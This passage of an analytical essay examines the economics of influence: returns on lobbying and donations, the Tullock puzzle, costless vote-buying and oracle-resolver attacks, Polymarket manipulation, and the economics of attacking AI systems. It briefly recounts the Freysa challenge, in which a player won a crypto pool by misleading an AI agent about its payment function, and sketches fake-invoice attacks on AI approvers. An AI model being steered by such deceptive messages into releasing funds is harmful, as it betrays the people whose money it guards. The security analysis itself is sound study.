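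Firms spend much less on campaign contributions than on lobbying, and the evidence that contributions pay is mixed. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared firms that had backed the narrow winner of an election with firms that had backed the narrow loser. The result of such a close race is nearly random, so any difference in share prices afterwards should reflect the value of having a politician the firm supported in office. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that they used almost 150,000 contributions across 18,744 races from 1980 to 2010. A win raised the firm's value by 0.05%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also tracked betting odds in 119 Senate races and again found no significant effect.

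This null result is compatible with very large returns on donations. The median firm was worth about $1 billion and gave only $3,750 per election cycle, so a 0.05% gain in its value would be $500,000, more than 130 times its contributions. In their summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say they can rule out gains above 0.3% of a firm's value, which is $3 million for the median firm. Their study is good evidence that donations don't greatly increase a company's value, but it doesn't show whether they are a bad investment.

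*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) used a similar method but found a very different result, a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% of firm value after close special elections. Special elections are rare, so the larger study probably deserves more weight for contributions in general.

Results from Brazil are stronger. *The Spoils of Victory* (2015), which looks at government contracts rather than share prices, reports that public works firms could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their contributions when they backed a winning congressional candidate from the ruling party. At the 10% profit margin from the tram example, though, $14 of contracts would bring only $1.40 of profit for each dollar donated. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) studied close mayoral races and found that politically connected firms became substantially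 more likely to win public contracts. Its definition of a connection includes supplying a campaign with goods or services and having an owner who belongs to a party in the candidate's coalition, so counting only donations would miss some of what firms do to gain influence.

### Average and marginal returns

The estimates for lobbying range from about $1.40 of profit per dollar to $220 per dollar.

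| Study | Decision | Estimated return per $1 | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday | More than $220 | The whole saving from a successful campaign |
| Chen and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday | $7 to $32 | Tax savings that go with $1 million of lobbying by the median firm |
| de Figueiredo and Silverman | University earmarks | $11 to $36 with a committee ally, about zero without | Average for universities that lobby |
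| Meng and Rode | Waxman-Markey bill | More than $4 | Average expected gain, from a model |
| Kang | Energy policies | $1.37 to $1.52 after costs | Average expected gain, including policies that failed |

Much of the difference between the figures comes from the choices already described. The largest figure is based on treating success as certain and giving each firm full credit for a law many firms wanted. The smallest includes adjustments for failure, opposition, and the chance that the policy would have passed anyway.

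Most of the figures are average returns, meaning the total gain divided by the total spent. An average can be a poor guide to the marginal return, which is the gain from the next dollar and is what a firm needs to know when deciding whether to spend more.

Kang's estimates show that the return on lobbying can fall sharply as spending rises. They cover a policy that has no chance of passing without lobbying and that nobody else lobbies on. A supporter who spends $66,000 raises the probability of enactment by 0.017 percentage points, and one who spends $3 million raises it by 0.050 points. If the policy is worth $800 million, the first $66,000 brings in an expected $136,000, about double the amount spent, but the next $2.9 million adds only $264,000. A firm that raised its spending to $3 million because of the early return would expect to lose most of that money.

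Chen and colleagues' figures have a similar shape. They related tax savings to the cube root of lobbying spending, so doubling the savings takes eight times the spending. In the version with the stronger instrument, the first $1 million is associated with $7.21 million in savings, and the second with about $1.9 million more. But they chose the cube root because the spending data were highly skewed, so this is weak evidence that returns fall at that rate.

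The universities provide better evidence. Lobbying 10% more brought them only 2.8% to 3.5% more in earmarks, so returns fall quickly as spending rises. De Figueiredo and Silverman couldn't reject the hypothesis that universities with committee allies were already spending until the last dollar brought in only a dollar, even though their average returns were above ten to one.

Very high average returns therefore don't prove that firms are leaving easy money behind.

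### How fast spending rises

The Waxman-Markey study is the clearest evidence that firms with more at stake spend more. The 2004 tax law is weaker evidence. Lobbying grew by 27% among firms with overseas operations, which stood to benefit from the tax holiday, and by 29% among politically active firms without them. The first group's average increase was larger in dollars, at $292,753 compared with $72,899, because it was already spending about four times as much.

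The number of lobbying reports that mention tax rose by about 29% among firms with overseas operations and 17% among other firms. This suggests that firms may respond to a new prize partly by moving their existing lobbyists onto it, which would not show up in total spending.

Many firms with something to gain spend nothing. More than half of the firms with overseas operations that Chen and colleagues studied reported no lobbying spending in the two years when Congress was considering the law. Most universities with a committee ally didn't lobby for earmarks either. A larger prize can therefore raise total spending both by drawing in firms that had stayed out and by making active firms spend more.

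Company size is a poor measure of the stakes. In Kang's data, the oil and gas coalition had about 20 times the revenue of the coal coalition but spent only 15% more on lobbying. Kang estimates that a policy directly affecting coal was worth $1.8 billion to the coal coalition, while an oil and gas policy was worth $1.2 billion to the oil and gas coalition.

Kang doesn't calculate how quickly spending rises with a policy's value, but the estimated formula implies an answer. When a coalition supports a policy alone and its effect is small, spending s raises the chance of enactment by roughly k × s^0.29, where k is a constant. The coalition chooses s to maximise

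V × k × s^0.29 − s

The best amount for a firm to spend is proportional to V^1.4, where V is the policy's value, because 1/(1 − 0.29) is about 1.4. If the policy becomes ten times as valuable, spending rises about 25 times. Lobbying spending would therefore be a growing share of the policy's value as that value increases.

By contrast, the attacker facing a fixed defence already succeeded most of the time, and its spending grew more slowly than the prize. A lobbyist who has moved the odds by a fraction of a percentage point still has plenty of room to improve them. An adversary whose hidden instruction already fools an AI system most of the time is more like that attacker, while one trying to wear down a well-defended system may be more like the lobbyist.

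The figure of 1.4 is only suggestive, because Kang did not observe spending on individual policies and the result depends on the assumed formula and on firms choosing their spending optimally. No study here directly measures how much more firms spend when a decision becomes ten times as valuable.

The evidence is clearer on how much firms spend relative to the stakes. The 93 firms in the tax study spent less than 0.5% of what they saved, and the coal coalition spent about 0.04% of what a typical policy was worth to it. In Tullock's simplest contest, two equal rivals would together spend 50% of the prize's value.

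## Why is influence so cheap compared with what it can win?

In 1972, Gordon Tullock pointed out that campaign spending in American politics was about $200 million, while public spending and regulation worth hundreds of billions of dollars appeared to be at stake. This gap, known as the Tullock puzzle, is at odds with his later contest formula, which predicts that rivals will spend much of a prize's value competing for it.

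Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that the gap was still there three decades later. Candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. They also compared what some industries gave to politicians with the government money those industries received. The figures are from around 2000, except for the sugar contributions, which date from 1985.

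| Industry | Contributions | Government money | Government money per $1 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | $50 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports | $770 |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | $6,700 |
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | $10,000 |
| Sugar | $192,000 | More than $5 billion over five years, mostly from consumers | $26,000 |

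Lobbying costs far more than donations, but it is still small compared with what it can win. Bloomberg Government puts total US lobbying in 2025 at about $5.3 billion. Federal outlays that fiscal year were $7.01 trillion (Burns, 2026, *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*), so lobbyists received about 76 cents for every $1,000 the government spent. The ratio has hardly changed in a generation. Interest groups spent about $1.5 billion a year on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, or 75 cents for every $1,000 of the 2000 budget.

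Federal spending is a crude measure of the stakes. It includes more than $1 trillion a year in debt service, which no lobbyist can redirect, and leaves out regulations that can make a company succeed or fail. But the gap is so wide that a better measure probably wouldn't close it. In an ordinary market, returns this high would attract more money until they fell.

### Donors who aren't buying anything

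Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most donors give as a form of consumption, like supporting a charity or a public radio station, rather than to buy policy. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion in campaign money in 2000. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, which is too little to buy a favour. Companies and unions donate through political action committees (PACs), which collect money from managers or members. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000.

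If donations were investments, they should grow with the amount government hands out. The three researchers tested this on elections for state governor from 1976 to 2000. Campaign spending rose roughly in line with personal income and, after they controlled for income, had no detectable relationship with state government spending. They also found that top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04% of national income spent on all campaigns.

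Executives don't seem to give purely for pleasure, though. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) cites research by Teso showing that company directors and executives provide 19% of federal campaign donations, and that their gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11% when the member joins a committee that matters to their firm. Consumption is also a poor explanation for lobbying, since few companies hire lobbyists for enjoyment. Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions in the late 1990s.

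### What an official can deliver

Money may buy little because officials have other people to please. A legislator seeking reelection needs voters and a party, and can raise campaign funds from small donors if an interest group stops giving. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

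They then ran their own test on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using a score from 0 to 100 for how often each member voted with the US Chamber of Commerce. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed the score by at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat moved it by more than 30. When they looked only at changes in each legislator's record over time, the effect of money disappeared.

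Even a legislator who sells a vote controls only one of the approvals a proposal needs. If a proposal needs five independent approvals and has a 50% chance of getting each, it passes about 3.1% of the time. A firm that raises one of those chances to 60% increases the overall probability to only about 3.8%.

Influence is hard to detect in recorded votes, however, because voters and journalists can see them. A company may find it easier to get a favourable clause into a bill while a committee is still drafting it. Some studies of votes do find an effect. *How a firm can induce legislators to adopt a bad policy* (Dahm, Dur and Glazer, 2012) cites one in which an extra $10,000 from banking interests made a House member about eight percentage points more likely to vote as the industry wanted.

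### Competing sellers and unenforceable bargains

Influence could also be cheap when several officials can each deliver the same favour, because a firm can pay whichever one asks for the least. *Follow the Money* (Grotteria, 2023) describes a theory by Grossman and Helpman in which small contributions can distort policy a great deal if politicians compete fiercely for them.

Dahm and colleagues show how this competition can bring the price down to zero. Suppose a legislature with five districts is voting on a tariff that would help one firm and cost each district €10 million. The firm is also planning a factory, worth €4 million to the district that gets it. The firm takes a vote for the tariff as a sign that a district would welcome the factory, and will choose at random among the districts that voted yes.

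If all five legislators vote yes, each district has a one-in-five chance of getting the factory, and that chance is worth €800,000. A legislator who switched to no would give up that chance, and the tariff would still pass four to one. So all five vote yes, and their districts end up €9.2 million worse off on average. The firm pays nobody. It also makes no promise that it could break, because it already wants to build where people will welcome it.

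Dahm and colleagues illustrate the idea with the National Football League. Lawrence O'Brien, a former aide to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that the league put off deciding where to place new teams while members of Congress hoped for one in their state, and used the delay to its advantage on legislation. But the legislators in the model can also reach a better outcome, in which exactly two vote yes and the tariff fails. None of the other three has a reason to switch, because switching would pass the tariff and cost that legislator's district €10 million for a one-in-three chance of a €4 million factory.

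Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that influence is cheap because politicians compete for a few donors' money. If it were such a bargain, other firms should start donating and bid up the price, yet most firms give nothing.

Corrupt deals are also risky because no court will enforce them. A firm that promised to pay once a policy was in place gains by withholding the payment, and an official who was paid in advance has no need to deliver. The official can also demand more once the firm has invested too much to walk away. For example, a firm might bribe an official for planning permission, build half a factory, and then face a demand for a second bribe before it can get a safety certificate. A firm that expects this will offer less at the start, or nothing.

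Reputation can partly replace a contract when the same people deal with each other for years. Bombardini and Trebbi cite a study which found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about a quarter of their revenue as soon as the senator left Congress. This suggests that clients had been paying for the relationship. But Dahm and colleagues cite evidence that members of Congress didn't punish groups that had backed their opponents, so politicians may not enforce these relationships very strictly.

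### Why more firms don't join in

About 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC in 2000, although each had revenue of more than $3 billion a year. One explanation is that getting started is expensive, because a firm must first find lobbyists and learn which officials matter. It also can't easily predict its return, since economists' estimates range from about $1.40 to $220 per dollar spent.

Grotteria found that a firm that lobbies in one year has an 88% chance of lobbying in the next. A high cost of starting to lobby would explain this, but so would continuing government business, which a defence contractor has every year. The median firm in Grotteria's data spent only $280,000 a year, so the cost of entry can't be much of an obstacle to a company with $3 billion in revenue. Nor does it explain why firms that already lobby spend so little, since they have already paid it.

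Free-riding could hold back both groups. Suppose a tariff is worth €1 billion to an industry of 100 equal firms. Each firm gains €10 million if the tariff passes, whoever paid for the campaign. A firm acting alone will stop spending when its next euro adds one euro to its own expected gain, even though that euro adds €100 to the industry's. The 2004 tax holiday was also open to firms that hadn't lobbied for it.

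Trade associations exist partly to overcome free-riding, which is less of a problem when a favour goes to a single company. Defence contracts often have one main winner, yet the defence industry has one of the widest gaps in the table.

### Costs that lobbying reports miss

Perhaps influence only looks cheap because the reports leave out much of what it costs. Grotteria argues that one of these costs comes from investors. Lobbying can help a firm become a leading government contractor, but rivals can take its place by lobbying harder, and a leader has more to lose if the government raises taxes or changes its policies. Investors therefore want a higher return for holding its shares. Grotteria found that shares in firms that lobby heavily returned 6% to 8% a year more than shares in firms that lobby little. On a company worth $1 billion, 6% is $60 million a year, far more than most firms spend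 on lobbying.

Grotteria's model, in which investors dislike risk and firms choose how much to spend on lobbying and research, reproduces the small lobbying budgets seen in practice. But Grotteria chose the model's settings to match data on firms and their share returns, so this result isn't an independent test. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because firms that face more political risk lobby more. Part of the extra return may therefore compensate investors for risk that existed before the firms began lobbying.

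Other costs are missing because firms hide them or don't have to report them. Bombardini and Trebbi explain that people who spend less than 20% of their time on lobbying don't have to register as lobbyists. Companies can also use their charitable foundations to seek influence. When a foundation gives money to a non-profit, the non-profit becomes 76% more likely to comment on the same proposed regulations as the company.

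Dark money, which is political spending from undisclosed sources, is even harder to trace. US "social welfare" groups can keep their donors secret, but can spend only half their money on politics. A group that receives a dollar can spend 50 cents on politics and give the rest to a second group, which spends 25 cents and passes on the remainder. If the chain is long enough, almost the whole dollar is spent on politics.

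Bombardini and Trebbi added up the forms of political influence they could measure for large US companies in 2015 and 2016: donations, lobbying, political charity, the hiring of former officials and the value to politicians of employees' votes. The total came to about $7 million for the average firm, or 0.05% of revenue, and the largest item was employees' votes, which the firm doesn't buy. They point out that the total is on the same scale as a chief executive's pay, while large firms typically spend 5% to 10% of revenue on research or on marketing.

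Hidden spending would have to be enormous to explain the gap between what influence costs and what it can win. Even if lobbying in 2025 cost ten times the reported figure, the total would still be less than 1% of federal outlays.

Some influence involves no spending to measure. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of a company that threatens to fund a legislator's opponent. If the legislator believes the threat and gives in, the company spends nothing.

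### The bribe that costs nothing

A promise can work in the same way. Dal Bó showed this in *Bribing Voters* (2004) with an example in which three neighbours jointly own a green space. A developer offers to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses, and the sale goes ahead if at least two of the neighbours vote yes. Suppose the sale would leave each neighbour €50,000 worse off, so all three oppose it.

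Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour €1 for voting yes, plus €50,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive, meaning that the sale would have failed without it. Each neighbour then faces these outcomes:

| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | €0 | €1 |
| One yes, one no | €0 | €1 (a €50,000 loss, €50,000 in compensation and €1) |
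| Both yes | −€50,000 | −€49,999 |

Voting yes is better by €1 in every row, so all three do it. The sale passes unanimously, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer owes €3 in total. A sole owner facing the same loss would have demanded at least €50,000. Dal Bó's result holds for committees of any size and for any voting rule short of unanimity, so spreading a decision over more people doesn't necessarily make it harder to corrupt.

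The developer must appear able to pay €100,002, the amount owed if exactly two neighbours voted yes, since both votes would then be decisive. The attack costs €3 but works only for someone who could credibly pay more than €100,000, which makes it an extreme case of the difference between a budget and actual spending.

According to the published version of *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007), the key condition is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. A secret ballot makes that difficult. But secrecy also protects members from criticism for voting the wrong way, and such criticism can make bribery expensive. If each neighbour would lose €5,000 worth of goodwill by voting yes, whatever the result, the developer would have to pay each of them at least that much. Dal Bó argues that this is why general elections need secret ballots while legislatures may do better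 with public votes.

The trick also fails if the neighbours can make binding agreements, or if a rival briber is competing for their votes. But Dal Bó notes that it can still work when a rival might enter, if entering costs the rival even a little.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, found that the cheapest way to capture a committee in their model is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority of its members. Each member accepts because the proposal looks certain to pass anyway. Larger committees are cheaper to capture in this model, but a stricter majority rule combined with a diverse membership raises the price.

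Dal Bó suggests that costless capture helps explain the Tullock puzzle. It probably explains only part of the puzzle, because legislators who vote in public and have to defend their votes are poor targets for this kind of bribe.

Blockchain votes may be better examples. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a similar attack on systems in which people vote on a fact, such as who won an election, so that a program can pay out bets. Whatever determines who gets paid is called the resolver. It can be a person, a data feed, a program or, as in these systems, a vote.

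Suppose the system pays €10 to everyone who votes with the majority and nothing to anyone else. An attacker promises €11 to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. Voting for the false answer now earns €10 if it wins and €11 if it loses, while voting for the truth earns nothing in the first case and €10 in the second. If everyone votes for the higher payoff, the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. The attacker can also lock the promised money in a program that pays out automatically, so voters don't have to trust the attacker to pay.

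### Comparing spending with the expected gain

A firm deciding how much to spend on lobbying considers its expected gain, which is the success gain multiplied by the swing value (ΔP × V). The Tullock puzzle instead compares what interest groups spend with everything at stake. If lobbying raises the chance of a $1 billion benefit by 0.05 percentage points, close to the average Kang found for energy policies, the expected gain is $500,000. A firm that spent $2 million would be wasting money, even though that is only 0.2% of the stake.

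The defence figures look less strange on this basis. The $134 billion is the total value of the contracts, most of which the industry has to spend on building weapons. With the 10% profit margin from the tram example, V would be about $13.4 billion. Contributions of $13.2 million would pay for themselves if they raised the chance of earning that profit by 0.1 percentage points.

Breaking even is only the upper limit on sensible spending. Suppose that raising spending by 1% raises ΔP by e%. The best amount to spend, s, at which the next dollar brings in exactly one dollar, is then

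s = e × ΔP × V

The estimates from Kang's energy study imply that e is about 0.29. If a firm stands to gain $1 billion and lobbying raises its chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, the expected gain is $500,000, and the firm should spend 0.29 times that, or $145,000. That is $1 for every $6,900 at stake, a ratio close to the one for crops in the table. The comparison is rough because the table counts donations rather than lobbying and total payments rather than profit. But the calculation shows that a well-informed firm could spend a tiny fraction of the stakes without missing an opportunity.

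This explanation depends on ΔP being small. It probably often is, because voters, party loyalty and the need for several separate approvals all limit what a payment to one official can change. Free-riding also reduces spending, because each firm counts only part of the benefit as its own V.

The sugar subsidy remains hard to explain. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate implying that, without the industry's contributions, the House would have rejected the subsidy in 1985 by 210 to 203. The House actually approved it by 267 to 146. If $192,000 made that difference, ΔP was close to 1 and the industry paid very little for what it won. The estimate may be too high, though, because donors often give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes contributions look more effective than they are.

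The tram bidder's expected gain depends heavily on ΔP. If the attack raised the bidder's chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points instead of 40, that gain would fall from €4 million to €5,000.

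## Do attacks on automated systems grow with the money they control?

Lobbying records seldom show how much a firm stood to gain or how much its spending changed the outcome. Some automated systems are easier to study because they hold a known sum and pay it out under published rules. Many of them run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, so researchers can see how much money was at stake even when they don't know what an attack cost.

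### A prize that grew with every attempt

In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it control of a pool of cryptocurrency and told it never to hand the money over. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message and try to change its decision. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500. The pool received 70% of the fees. After 195 players had made 482 attempts, one of them won $47,316 by misleading the model about what its payment function did.

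Message number n cost 10 × 1.0078ⁿ⁻¹ dollars, so the 482 messages together cost about

10 × (1.0078⁴⁸² − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ $53,000

The players therefore spent slightly more in total than the winner collected, which is close to Posner's prediction that rivals will together spend as much as the prize is worth. The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. That was 0.95% of the prize, so paying made sense for anyone who thought the message had a higher chance than that of winning.

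But this doesn't show that a larger prize attracts more spending, because the spending itself built up the prize. The pool started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's code. Adding 70% of $53,000 brings it to about $40,000, and the remaining gap may come from changes in the dollar price of ether, the currency the players used. The fee rule also kept the price of an attempt roughly proportional to the pool. The formula implies that a player needed a 0.9% chance of success to break even when the pool held $10,000 and a 1.1% chance when it held $40,000, so a larger pool didn't make an attempt a better bet.

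For the second round, the developers cut the maximum fee to $20 because the cost had scared people away, and a player eventually won $12,920. If fees supplied that whole pool, players must have sent more than 900 messages, nearly twice as many as in the first round, although the prize was only about a quarter as large. Low fees may have mattered more to players than the size of the prize, but Freysa was also better known by then.

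### Bets that depend on one report

Prediction markets offer a less artificial test. On Polymarket, one of the largest, people bet on events such as elections and missile strikes, and a program pays the winners once a resolver has reported the result. For a bettor who can influence the resolver, the swing value is the payout on the bet.

Unlike the tram bidder, a bettor can choose the size of that swing value. If an outcome looks unlikely, a share that pays $1 might cost 5 cents, so $50,000 would buy a possible payout of $1 million. The only limit is how much other people will bet on the opposite result. Someone who finds a cheap way to corrupt the resolver can therefore create a prize by placing a bet.

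Polymarket sends disputed results to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Anyone can propose a result by putting up $750, and anyone else can challenge it and force a vote (Cryptonewz, 2025). In March 2025, a market on a deal between Ukraine and the United States, with about $7 million in bets, paid out as though the two countries had made the deal, although neither had confirmed one. Many users suspected that a large token holder had swung the vote. Polymarket agreed that the market had closed too soon, but it kept the result and refused refunds.

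The $750 is about 0.01% of the money bet, but an attack would cost more than that, because a challenger can stop a false proposal and the attacker would also need enough votes. Nobody has shown what the suspected holder spent or won. According to DL News, UMA votes stay secret until polling ends, and holders who vote with the minority lose money. Secrecy hinders bribery, as it does in Dal Bó's committees, but the penalty may help an attacker, because a small holder who expects a large one to vote for a false answer has a reason to vote the same way.

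The number of disputes is also a poor measure of attacks. DL News reports that UMA had resolved thousands of disputes without incident. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform by the end of the year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch. With $59 million in bets, even honest traders had plenty of reason to dispute the outcome.

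### Threats, maps and a weather sensor

Some attackers target the person whose report the voters will rely on. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile didn't count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (2026), Fabian describes messages asking him to say that only fragments had landed. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. A bettor offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading him, so the bettor would owe nothing if the attempt failed.

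One sender claimed to be facing a $900,000 loss and promised to spend "no less than that to finish you". Fabian went to the police and did not change his report. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

The pressure on the journalist grew along with the money. About $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10, when the requests were still polite, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Traders bet another $7 million during the dispute, and the death threats came five days after the missile strike. The higher stakes may not be the whole reason for the threats, because by then the polite requests had failed and time was running out. The threats also cost almost nothing to send.

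In an earlier case, from November 2025, people had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, according to investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed. Here is an example* (2025). Polymarket relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed a false Russian advance just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, that the bet paid out, and that the advance then disappeared.

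The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit, but dates it to the night of November 15–16, US Eastern time. That is at least several hours later than 404 Media reported, which matters because an edit made after the payout couldn't have caused it. Responsible Statecraft says a member of the institute's staff apparently made the edit, and notes that the statement doesn't mention betting. The link to the bet is plausible but unproven.

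France's weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police that someone had tampered with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that bettors had twice won money on unexpected temperature spikes in April 2026, and that the service suspected a betting scam. On each of the two days, betting on Paris temperatures was more than double its usual volume, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

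The apparent link between stakes and attacks could exist because attacks increase the amount bet. Someone planning to heat the sensor would bet more than usual, and a strange temperature reading would attract other traders.

### Pushing the price of bitcoin for ten seconds

The best measurements come from bets that a computer settles using a market price. In February 2026, Polymarket began offering a new contract every five minutes that paid $1 if bitcoin ended the five minutes no lower than it began. The price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader could buy the "up" side and then, in the last few seconds, buy enough bitcoin to raise the price to at least its starting level.

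Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared trading from July to October 2025, before the contract existed, with trading in its first eight weeks. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50% relative to the earlier pattern.

The increase was far larger when pushing the price could change the result. In the roughly 6% of periods when the betting odds were still close to even ten seconds before the end, the late increase was about 3.9 times that in other periods. A price move caused by real news should mostly last, but about a quarter of the move in these periods reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

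The three economists then took the 10% of periods with the largest late surges relative to their usual trading, and measured how often the less likely side won when the surge favoured it. The difference between that rate and the rate in ordinary periods gives a rough estimate of the success gain, ΔP.

| Market's chance for the favourite | Underdog wins in ordinary periods | Underdog wins after a push in its favour | Difference |
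|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 24 points |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% | 39 points |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% | 37 points |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% | 46 points |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% | 33 points |

The last row implies very large profits. A trader who spent $1,000 on shares at 10 cents each would get 10,000 shares, worth $3,420 on average if about a third of the pushes worked. The true success gain is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the table also counts large late orders placed for ordinary reasons as pushes, and those orders would also move the price towards the side they favoured.

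Moving the price took less money than the size of the bitcoin market might suggest, because the attacker only had to influence the final seconds and could sell the bitcoin afterwards. In a typical five-minute period, Binance traded $3.15 million of bitcoin, while about 105,000 of the $1 contracts changed hands on Polymarket. A trader who bought $1 million of bitcoin and sold it at a price 0.02% lower would need access to the full $1 million but would lose only $200 plus fees.

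Attackers also seem to have looked for times when moving the price was cheaper. Of the periods with the largest surges, 44% fell on weekends, compared with 27% of other periods. A larger share than usual also came overnight in thin trading, when an order of the same size moves the price further.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the suspect periods and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost most of that money. The $8.2 million figure is less reliable than the trading patterns, because the economists chose accounts that had made at least $2,000 in the suspect periods. Some of those traders may just have been lucky, and lucky traders would also tend to break even in the other periods. The figure also leaves out betting fees and any losses on the bitcoin itself, so it doesn't measure how much the attackers spent.

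Polymarket's older fifteen-minute contract, which has the same settlement rule, helps separate the size of the prize from the chance of winning it. It was the most heavily traded of these contracts before the five-minute one launched, so there was plenty of money to win. Yet the fifteen-minute contract's launch raised late trading on Binance by only about 7%, with no sign of the price reversing afterwards. Over fifteen minutes, the price has more time to move well away from the starting point, so a push of a given size is much less likely to change the outcome.

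In August 2026, after press coverage of the research, Polymarket switched to settling the contracts on average prices. From August 14, the average for the five-minute contract covered 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price. The extra surge in closely balanced periods disappeared, and late pushes no longer helped the underdog.

A group of 921 accounts, chosen in the same way, made $7.4 million in suspect periods during the 79 days before the change and $8,000 during the 79 days after the new rule took full effect. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since a group chosen for past winnings usually does worse later. But that doesn't explain why the pushes stopped working, and Dai and colleagues found little evidence that attackers had switched to spreading their orders over the full minute.

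All this is strong evidence that attackers respond to the expected gain, ΔP × V, but weaker evidence about V alone. The study compares periods in which a push was more or less likely to change the result, but doesn't compare large pots with small ones, so it doesn't show whether ten times the money would attract ten times the effort.

### Why many weak targets stay untouched

Many badly protected systems survive even though attackers respond quickly to profitable openings. Many internet users choose weak passwords and ignore security advice, yet most come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, argues that this is because criminals who attack large numbers of people have to make a profit on average, counting the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account,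 but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than those accounts would bring in.

The same arithmetic applies to companies that use AI. Suppose 1,000 companies let an AI system approve invoices, and ten of the systems would pay a fake invoice for €50,000. To find those ten, a criminal would have to prepare a convincing invoice for each company, at €800 per invoice. Trying all 1,000 would cost €800,000 and bring in €500,000, so the criminal doesn't attack any of them, although someone who already knew which ten were weak could spend €8,000 and take €500,000.

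If the systems would pay fake invoices for €100,000, the same campaign would bring in €1 million and make a profit. All 1,000 companies could then face an attack, including the 990 whose systems would refuse to pay. Doubling the prize would raise the attackers' spending from zero to €800,000. Cutting the cost of each attempt below €500 would also make the campaign profitable, even at the original prize.

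A shortage of skilled attackers can also protect a target. If 50 criminal groups are capable of a difficult attack and each can manage one a month, they will choose the 50 most profitable targets. The 51st may go untouched even if it is weak and valuable. It could move into the top 50 if its value rose, but if every target became more valuable, nothing might change until more groups learned how to attack.

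These explanations are less reassuring for a city awarding a tram contract. The tender is public, so bidders don't have to search thousands of targets for the money, and each bidder knows what winning would be worth to it. Freysa and the Polymarket contracts were similarly exposed. Freysa's developers had published its code and instructions, and bettors could read in Polymarket's rules what would settle each bet.

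Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies face too few attacks to justify a robust model, one that attackers can't reliably fool. They cite a 2022 survey of data poisoning that found no real-world examples. They also cite research showing that most people who work with machine learning know little about such attacks, so some may have gone unnoticed.

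Robust models tend to make more ordinary mistakes, so Raff and colleagues argue that a company gains from one only if it faces enough attacks. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model is wrong no more often under attack than at other times. If a successful attack costs the company as much as an ordinary mistake, it should accept a loss of accuracy of at most A × p, where A is the normal model's accuracy and p is the share of its decisions that come under attack. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of decisions, that is 0.95 percentage points. Training a robust model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, which makes it even less attractive.

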